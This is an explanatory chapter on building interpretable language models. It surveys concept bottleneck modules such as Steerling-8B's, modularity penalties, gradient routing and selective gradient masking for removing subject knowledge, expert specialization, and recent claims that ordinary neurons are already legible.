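After training a ParityTransformer, researchers still have to work out what each feature means. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the meanings first. They work at Guide Labs, which sells this approach and has built a product called Clarity around the resulting model, Steerling-8B.

They first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which gave about 14 million distinct tags. They then grouped similar tags, removed incoherent groups, merged near-duplicates, and had a language model name the remaining groups. The final library has 33,732 concepts. A smaller network then labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text with these concepts, one passage at a time.

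People generally found the names sensible. For 34 of the concepts, annotators saw words typical of the concept's passages and rated several possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The labels on individual passages are less reliable. On new passages, a language model rated the relevance of the chosen concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means moderately present.

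The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and u is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training. The residual, ε, is what remains. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of a named part, an unnamed part and a residual part. A user could check, for example, how much a publishing concept added to the score for "journal".

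These parts add up to the original vector, so in normal use the output layer receives the same h as it would without the module. Any effect on the network has to come from training, which minimises

prediction loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

with equal weights on all four.

- The concept loss compares the model's concept activity with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the model combines its probabilities for the masked tokens it has to predict there. If a concept has probability 0.5 at each of two such tokens, its probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
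- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to rebuild the part of h that the labelled concepts leave out.
- The independence loss penalizes correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the unnamed concepts, not the transformer's own weights. The unnamed part is therefore much like an SAE fitted alongside the model. Training also applies dropout to the residual, at 10 percent at first and 30 percent later, to discourage the model from relying on it.

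Removing the residual would force every prediction through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, but the loss rose and accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36 to 31 percent, so they kept the residual.

### How much bypasses the named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction goes through the concept module with

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

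where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score. The average was 0.876 for the base model, so the residual accounted for about 12 percent. After further training to follow instructions, the residual's share was about 11 percent.

The share that bypasses the named concepts is larger, because the measure also counts the unnamed ones. If the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1, the measure is 0.875, although the named concepts supply only an eighth of the total. The measure can also be misleading when contributions cancel. If the named part adds 5 to a score, the unnamed part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 0.91, although the final score equals the residual's contribution.

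Part of the residual arises because Madsen and colleagues, to save memory, restricted all the unnamed directions to a space of 256 dimensions, while h has 4,096. In a smaller model, removing this restriction raised the concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90.

A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that includes information about gender. They argue that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction, but about 135,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions have to overlap. The module also doesn't explain how the transformer's layers computed h, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that it makes the whole model understandable.

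### Do the concepts become more readable with scale?

To study scaling, Madsen and colleagues added the module to two types of model. One predicts the next token, as most language models do. The other is a diffusion model like Steerling-8B, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. All four measures they tracked improved with training compute in both types. The table compares the trend from the smaller diffusion models with Steerling-8B's actual results.

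| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between named and unnamed parts | lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between concept names and the tokens they promote (1–5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The concept loss is not very informative by itself. The labelling network assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each new passage, so a module that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

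Training directly rewards the first two measures and puts pressure on the third, so it isn't surprising that they improve with more training. The match between names and tokens is better evidence, because nothing in the smaller models' training directly rewarded it. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most fit the concept's name. Steerling-8B's average rating was 3.77, just below the level at which most of the tokens fit. This measure improved mainly with more training text, while the first two improved mainly with model size.

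The trend across models also didn't hold throughout Steerling-8B's own training. The dependence between the named and unnamed parts rose sharply in the last third of pretraining. It fell to 1.55 after further training with a revised loss, then rose to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions.

A named direction for a concept didn't guarantee control over it either. When the researchers added concepts' directions to the pretrained model's layers, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. They then trained the model to respond to such changes. After this and other later training, the average strength of the intended concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

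### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept module adds a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with scale. They trained models with and without the module at several compute budgets, C, and estimated the lowest loss each type could reach at each budget. They then fitted

lowest loss = a × C^α

If the module didn't change α, the ratio between the two losses would be the same at every budget. An α closer to zero would make the loss fall more slowly as the budget grew, so the gap would widen.

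| Type of model | α without module | α with module | Fall in loss from 10× compute, without | Fall in loss from 10× compute, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% | 15% |

The exponents moved in the favourable direction for both types, so the gap shows no sign of widening over the range tested. But the fits don't show a constant gap, because a change in α means the gap changes with scale. Taken literally, they imply that models with the module would eventually predict better than those without it.

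Madsen and colleagues have a more plausible explanation. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This puts small models at a greater disadvantage than large ones, which makes loss fall faster as models grow. If so, the exponents are of little use for estimating how much the module hurts performance in large models, where the disadvantage has mostly gone.

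For next-token models, the best number of parameters also grew faster with compute when the module was added, in proportion to C^0.621 rather than C^0.528. Ten times the compute would therefore call for a model 4.2 times as large with the module, compared with 3.4 times without it. The estimated loss at unlimited compute fell from 1.86 to 1.19 with the module. A concept module doesn't make the text more predictable, so this drop also suggests that the small models are distorting the fit.

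The range of compute budgets is narrow for a claim about scale. The budgets Madsen and colleagues list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about a 50-fold range, although they describe it as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², almost 250 times the largest of these. Its loss was 2.72, whereas the simple power law above had predicted 2.25 and a more flexible formula that includes a minimum possible loss had predicted 2.61.

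The second forecast was fairly close, which suggests that models with the module scale predictably. But measuring how much the module reduces performance at 8 billion parameters would require a second model of the same size, trained in the same way without the module.

Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other developers' open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 for Llama 2 7B, 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. That is respectable for the compute used, but the models also differ in their data and design, so the scores can't show how much the concepts reduce performance.

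## Can training put a function in a chosen part of the network?

Steerling-8B's named concepts describe one vector near the output. A developer may instead want to choose which part of the network handles a subject, for example to be able to delete that part later. In small models, training can confine much of what a network learns about a subject to a few chosen neurons, and deleting them removes most of that knowledge. The neurons don't each need a single meaning, as an invented four-neuron network shows.

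| Arrangement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning each | viruses | tennis | birds | opera |
| Gathered by subject | viruses, birds | viruses, birds | tennis, opera | tennis, opera |

Every neuron in the top row is easy to name, but removing biology requires finding neurons 1 and 3 among the others. In the bottom row, deleting the left half removes biology and leaves everything else, even though no neuron there has a single meaning.

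### Making long connections expensive

Weight decay and L1 penalties take no account of a neuron's position. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the output nor the penalty, so an ordinary layer has no meaningful layout. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave it one with a method they call brain-inspired modular training. They arrange each layer's neurons in a row, stack the rows, and add this penalty to the loss:

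λ Σ d|w|

Here w is the weight of a connection and d is its length, measured as the distance along the row plus the gap between rows. A similar term covers the biases. If the rows had no width, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. With rows 2 units wide and 0.1 apart, a connection from one end of a row to the opposite end of the next row receives about 21 times the penalty of an equally strong one straight across.

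Gradient descent can get stuck with strongly connected neurons far apart. Every 200 steps, the method therefore ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights. It then swaps each of the top few with another neuron in the same layer, choosing the swap that shortens the connections most. Swaps don't change the network's predictions.

On simple tasks, the structure is visible in a drawing of the network. A network trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ split into two separate modules, one for each formula. Another, trained to add numbers modulo 59, formed three modules, but removing any one cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. These modules looked separate in the drawing but had to work together, much as several frequencies did in the modular-addition network described earlier.

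Liu, Gan and Tegmark say performance fell modestly or not at all. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent on handwritten digits and stayed at 100 percent on three other classification tasks. The error on one formula rose almost elevenfold, but only to 0.0013.

The method needs no labels, but it gives the developer little control over where a function ends up. In the modular-addition task, changing the starting weights by about a millionth produced a noticeably different network. All these networks were tiny, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark left open whether the method would work in large language models. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning and adds a way to detect the modules automatically rather than by eye.

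### Separate clusters without separate jobs

A developer can also fix the boundaries in advance and penalize connections that cross them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already shown that training could make small networks easier to divide into clusters with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters help with interpretation. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into matching clusters and compute

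C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training then minimises the prediction loss minus λC. If a matrix has two weights of 2 within clusters and two weights of 1 between them, C is 8/10 = 0.8. Halving the weights between clusters raises it to 8/8.5 = 0.94. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves C unchanged, so training can't reduce this penalty just by shrinking all the weights equally.

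Ordinary networks scored poorly. Even when an algorithm searched for the best two clusters in a CIFAR-10 classifier, C was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Golechha and colleagues usually assigned neurons arbitrarily to four equal blocks for training, because starting from the algorithm's clusters gave no lasting advantage.

The penalty made circuits smaller. Researchers pruned each CIFAR-10 network down to the connections it needed to recognize a given class, and the ordinary network's circuits had 61 percent more parameters on average than those of the network trained with the penalty. The penalized connections made up less than 0.4 percent of the network, so removing them can't directly explain the difference. The penalty must have changed how the rest of the network computed its answers, unless the pruning search worked differently on the two networks.

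But the clusters didn't specialize any more than arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary model. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but groups in the ordinary network specialized in particular classes too. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters didn't specialize in particular kinds of question in either the clustered or the ordinary version, and the clustered version performed worse.

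The penalty had some effect in GPT-2 small. In the ordinary model, often three or four groups could each predict the right word with the others switched off, compared with usually only one or two in the clustered model. So the penalty made the clusters less interchangeable but didn't give them recognizable functions.

These results also corrected an earlier claim that training for modularity benefits interpretability. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) made that claim in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, which Golechha withdrew in July 2025. The later study did not find the expected benefits, and suggests that the penalty may divide the network at the wrong level of detail.

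### Stronger groups, equally mixed neurons

The clearest evidence that the two aims can come apart is from a penalty called TopoLoss, which encourages neighbouring units to have similar weights. It places units on a two-dimensional grid and adds

α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

to the loss, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two adjacent units. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested it on a 12-layer vision transformer. They trained three copies at each of three penalty strengths, using about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes.

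To measure whether a small group of units had a large effect, they found the 16 units most active for a class. They copied those units' activities from an image of that class into the model while it processed an image of another class, and recorded how much the class score changed. They then divided this by the change from copying 16 random units. For single neurons, they used

M = (H_max − H) / H_max

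where H is the entropy of a neuron's activity across the classes and H_max is its largest possible value. M is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them.

| Penalty α | Effect of top 16 units relative to random units | Single-neuron score M | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

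At the strongest penalty setting, the relative effect of the top units rose by two-thirds, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. The single-neuron score barely changed. In both the ordinary and the strongly penalized models, it equals the score of a neuron that responds equally to about 34 of the 100 classes.

This supports the distinction, but with less certainty than the reported p-value of under 0.0001 suggests. That calculation counts 60 combinations of class and training run as separate observations, although each setting had only three runs. When Ranka and colleagues compared averages for whole runs, p was 0.082. The single-neuron score, like the class selectivity index described earlier, would also miss a neuron with one clear meaning shared by several classes.

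Ranka and colleagues chose the top units by activity, not position. Under the strongest penalty, these units were only 6 percent closer together on the grid than in the ordinary model. The penalty therefore seems to have concentrated influence in the most active units more than it moved them together. In a smaller 4-layer transformer, the relative effect never exceeded 1.42.

SAEs fitted to the strongly penalized models had 11 percent fewer active features, which could mean less superposition. But accuracy had also fallen, and differences in accuracy accounted for much of the variation in the number of active features across models. The result is also hard to interpret because the SAEs averaged more than 1,100 active features per token, although the study describes them as keeping only 32.

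### Choosing which weights learn from which data

None of these penalties lets a developer decide which function goes where. Gradient routing does, by using labels on the training data. During training, a gradient tells the optimizer how to change each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest case the mask is 1 where the example may change the network and 0 where it may not. For a layer's activity a, the code computes

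mask × a + (1 − mask) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the mask has no effect on the prediction and changes only what the network learns from it.

The first experiment used this to split the 32-number code of an autoencoder for handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 could update only the top half of the code, and digits 5 to 9 only the bottom half. An L1 penalty on the code encouraged the halves to specialize. A separate decoder that received only the bottom half could reproduce digits 5 to 9, but drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by default, since a code learned from only five of the digits normally works well for the other five.

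Cloud and colleagues chose a single number in the residual stream of a 303-million-parameter language model to represent California. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients to every other number in the stream across 13 layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with the chosen number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the gradients had been blocked only for "California". Increasing that number made the model write about California.

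They call this spread to related data "absorption". They think routed examples create useful features in the chosen part of the network, and that these features also help with related unlabelled examples. This would lower the error on those examples and so weaken the training signal for learning the same thing elsewhere.

Deleting the chosen part can then remove a capability. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first caused general damage, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training on two virology documents. The loss on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before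 the deletion, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the deletion had affected more than the prediction of those words.

### A more thorough version

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking at Anthropic and in its fellows program. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the subject they want to remove, and treat three kinds of training data differently:

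| Training data | Parts used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | whole network | reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | all but the reserved weights | all but the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | whole network | all weights |

After training, researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Because the network was already running without those weights when it trained on text with other labels, removing them should do less damage than deleting neurons from an ordinary model.

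The variant masks the gradients of weights instead of activities. Masking an activity's gradient also stops it from reaching earlier layers, which disrupts their training. It doesn't prevent the subject's data from changing the weights that carry activity out of the layer.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained models on filtered data. A weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

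The results are expressed as compute penalties. A penalty of 38 percent means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38 percent less training compute. The aim is a high penalty for biology.

| Method | Biology | Related fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

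Filtering improved general knowledge because the number of training steps stayed fixed, so more of them went to other subjects. Masking removed the most biology and preserved more related knowledge than the strict filter. But the weak filter removed almost as much biology and did far less damage to related knowledge. Masking is therefore worthwhile mainly if removing the last few percent of biology knowledge matters. Shilov and colleagues think it could in larger models, which can learn from very few examples.

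Part of the success comes from the model never learning biology well. It already had an 85 percent compute penalty on biology before the reserved weights were deleted, so most of the knowledge wasn't in those weights. Another version came closer to putting it there by reserving 256 neurons per layer and allowing biology text to update some shared weights. Its penalty on biology was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent afterwards. A developer could then keep the complete model for trusted users and release the version without the reserved weights.

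### Can the model relearn what it lost?

A little more training can undo a method that only hides knowledge. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues trained each Wikipedia model further on data that was half biology, and counted the steps until its loss on biology fell to the level of an ordinary model's.

| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a trained model's representations of the subject | 50 |
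| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Each step included about 260,000 tokens of biology. Masking was seven times as robust as RMU and about as robust as filtering. Filtering is a sensible upper limit for masking, which is meant to have the same effect as leaving the data out of training.

The masked model also had slightly worse general knowledge, which could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training was stopped early, so that all the models started with equal general knowledge. The masked model again took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, but its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

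Even if a model resists retraining, a user can still put the missing information into a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. Their models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so they measured loss instead, and the results may not carry over to much larger models.

### When labels are missing or wrong

The penalties on distance, clusters and neighbouring weights need no labels, but routing needs someone to label at least part of the data on the chosen subject beforehand. Selective gradient masking also needs a sample of text that is reliably about something else. In the main Wikipedia experiment, this sample was 10 percent of the non-biology text.

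Missing labels do little harm. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove Spanish. When they left 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After deletion, it performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7 percent of the unmasked total. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them.

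The leaked share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues also found direct evidence of absorption. With no masks applied, Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights, relative to their size, than English text did.

Absorption seems to depend on letting the parts of the network work together. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with a design that sends labelled stories about forests through one MLP and all other stories through another. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, deleting the forest MLP didn't remove the knowledge, because the other MLP had learned it from the unlabelled ones. Routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did with incomplete labels, but the more data they routed, the worse the model predicted other stories.

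If someone labels an English story as Spanish, only the reserved weights learn from it, and deleting them discards what they learned. Filtering loses the story too. Across many combinations of missing and wrong labels, masking usually removed more Spanish than filtering did, but the resulting models predicted English worse. This gap in English was largest when the labels were good. When every Spanish story was labelled, filtering removed Spanish just as well as masking.

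Routing can also separate behaviours when labels are scarce. Cloud and colleagues trained a program to move around a small grid towards a diamond and away from a ghost, but labelled only some games with which one it had reached. They routed the labelled games to separate diamond and ghost modules and let the remaining games update both. When labels were available 5 percent of the time, the program using the diamond module did about as well as the other methods did with labels 30 percent of the time. A program trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when the reward depended on which square it reached, but to seek out a nearby ghost when the reward was the same for either square.

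### Do experts specialize without labels?

Many recent language models already have modules, although developers adopted them for efficiency. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert not selected.

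*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that toy mixture-of-experts autoencoders had more monosemantic representations than dense networks with a similar loss. Experts specialized in coherent features when the starting weights encouraged it. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models by testing whether a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a kind of LaTeX code. In mixture-of-experts models, the best neuron often identified the concept nearly perfectly, while in dense models it usually took a combination of several neurons.

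The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models was greatest when the router selected a small share of the experts. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, did worse than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6 percent. A mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters outperformed a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between architectures.

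However, the comparison favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert for each concept, and more experts give more chances to find a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. A neuron that identifies one concept well may still respond to others, so the test is better evidence that concepts are localized than that neurons have a single meaning.

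Whole experts may be a more useful unit to describe. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of them and found that they typically handled narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also reports fine-grained specialization. In every layer examined, more than half of the SAE features had exactly one dominant expert, which could differ between features.

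Because experts specialize narrowly, a developer can't remove a whole subject by deleting one expert. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) therefore applies selective gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, general text updates only the original ones, and both update the router. The router can't select the removable experts on general text, so the original experts learn to process it without them. The method is intended to make hazardous knowledge in the original experts fade as the removable ones take over. But it freezes attention and all the other shared weights, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain after the removable experts were deleted.

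## Are ordinarily trained networks already legible?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that most neurons in recent language models already have a recognizable meaning, even though nobody trained them to have one. If they are right, regularizers that aim to give each neuron one meaning have less to add than earlier results indicated. Following a whole computation is harder, because a large model relies on many thousands of neurons for every token.

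Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the current debate in October 2026 with the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and now thinks he and others misread it. He presents the essay's argument as a working hypothesis.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took such neurons as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have fewer neurons than concepts to represent, which is the idea behind the toy model of superposition.

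Researchers had studied these neurons partly with synthetic images, which a program adjusts until a neuron is as active as possible. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, says Cammarata distrusts the older images because the training photographs include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appear in the synthetic images, whether or not the neuron responds specifically to animals.

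Cammarata constrained the program so that its images activated the network the way real photographs do. He also looked at what made the neuron's response most negative. The neuron then appeared to detect a V shape. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat all activated it, while balls, wheels and round faces had the opposite effect.

A second example came from a 2020 study that Cammarata co-wrote, in which a car feature seemed to be spread over a group of dog neurons and read back out by later layers. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, he thinks instead that the "dog" neurons detect a symmetrical object facing the camera, and that their signal continues into separate circuits for cars and dogs.

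This weakens two famous pieces of evidence for superposition, but it doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere. A label as broad as "V shape" can also fit many things after the fact. The label is more convincing if it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to new images, including those that should lower its activity.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixed neurons come from what he calls recursive generalization. In this process, a neuron first detects one thing, then during training begins to detect others, each related to something it already detects. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

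Enough plausible steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a story about how a neuron's responses expanded is weak evidence by itself. The order in which the neuron acquired those responses is better evidence, and researchers can check it with copies of the network saved during training. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least legible neurons, their responses expanded to related concepts. Even a related response can make a short description wrong; for example, a label that covered only "iy" would miss "do it yourself".

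### Retraining InceptionV1

Early researchers found almost no neurons they could easily interpret in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", along with weak tools that made the problem look worse. After architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, he found that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The model's size and training data were unchanged.

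The improvements were meant to help the network learn, so better legibility was a side effect. But the 99 to 100 percent figure comes from a network with several improvements at once, so we can't tell from it how much any one of them contributed. Measuring that would require versions of InceptionV1 with a single change each, judged with the same tools.

Leiphone names ConvNeXt as an example of the modern designs with readable last layers. Unlike the original InceptionV1, ConvNeXt has shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream. Shortcuts could plausibly affect legibility, because a layer without them has to pass along everything that later layers need, and some of its neurons may relay information instead of detecting anything new. But ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in many other ways, including how it normalizes activity.

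Leiphone also reports that people could interpret many more of the original InceptionV1's neurons with the new tools than with the old ones, so part of the rise in interpretable neurons from almost none to almost all came from the tools rather than from training. A fair comparison would use the new tools on both the original and improved networks, and would show a smaller gap than the headline figures imply.

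Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Smaller versions had coarser neurons. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network would have a separate neuron for each.

To test a severe shortage of neurons, he cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all 10 were readable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to various round shapes.

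This goes against a simple version of the superposition hypothesis, in which a shortage of neurons always produces arbitrary mixtures of features. It is less of a problem for the toy model, which predicts mixing only when features are rare. Curves and edges appear in nearly every photograph, so sharing neurons between features may never have been worthwhile in an early vision layer. Language has far more rare features, so a language model with a similar shortage of neurons would be a harder test.

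### Counting readable neurons in language models

Modern language models often use a slightly more complicated neuron than the ReLU neuron described earlier. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a value u, and its activity is

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g)

and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls each one a pole of the neuron.

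In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often along with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

The percentages depend on judgements such as how weak an activation to include and what counts as one job. Including weaker activations adds "related" jobs. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Similar idioms in two languages could be counted as one job or two. For these reasons, Cammarata advises treating the figures as a rough guide.

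Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If 90 percent of poles had one main job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81 percent of neurons would have one main job on each side, and even those could have two jobs in total. The toy model's shared code (1, −1), in which two features share one neuron, would look perfectly clean when counted by poles, so clean poles are not evidence against this kind of superposition.

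Older estimates were far lower. The OpenAI project that Cammarata started, which used GPT-4 to describe neurons, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since 2023, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the improvement came from the networks themselves.

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The tests cover whether weak activations matter, how many different roles each neuron has, and whether a written description can predict what the neuron does.

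For the first question, they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations each time the model ran. The loss rose by 2.9 percent, so the model still worked fairly well without them. This addresses the problem that undermined the SoLU results, where neurons looked clean at high activity but carried other information in weak activations that a later step scaled up.

A 2.9 percent rise in loss isn't negligible, though, so the weak activations do contribute something. Madsen and colleagues fitted a trend for ordinary next-token models in which loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.06. On that trend, the rise would be equivalent to training with nearly 40 percent less compute. The comparison is rough because the trend comes from much smaller models.

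Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones took its output as input, then grouping similar patterns into "modes." Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

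Grouping by role has an advantage over grouping by the texts that activate a neuron, because two texts can look unrelated and still lead to the same next step. But it also lets a researcher call a neuron clean when its activating texts look mixed, so these results aren't directly comparable with scores based on text alone.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which a second model used in three ways:

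- It judged whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activity token by token. Researchers put the predictions in place of the real activity, and this repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
- It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

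The test behind the 95 percent figure is the least demanding, because random text will rarely resemble a passage about Colorado. A description could score well on it without distinguishing Colorado from Utah. The repair test is stronger, since it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model needs from the neuron. But it covers only cases where the neuron is highly active, which is where descriptions work best.

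### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic used a tool called the J-lens to read these vectors as tokens.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what activates it, the neuron mixes two unrelated subjects, but in both cases its output promotes "John". An automated description of the texts that activate it did not mention the name.

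Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, which suggests that output vectors rarely mix unrelated concepts. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so if it combined French text with dates, for example, the neuron would add both whenever it was active with the right sign, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one.

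They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. So someone who knows what a vector means in one layer can usually reuse that knowledge in another.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. So a fact can be distributed across many neurons and still be readable, in the sense that a person can recognize what each one contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) covers steering and unlearning.

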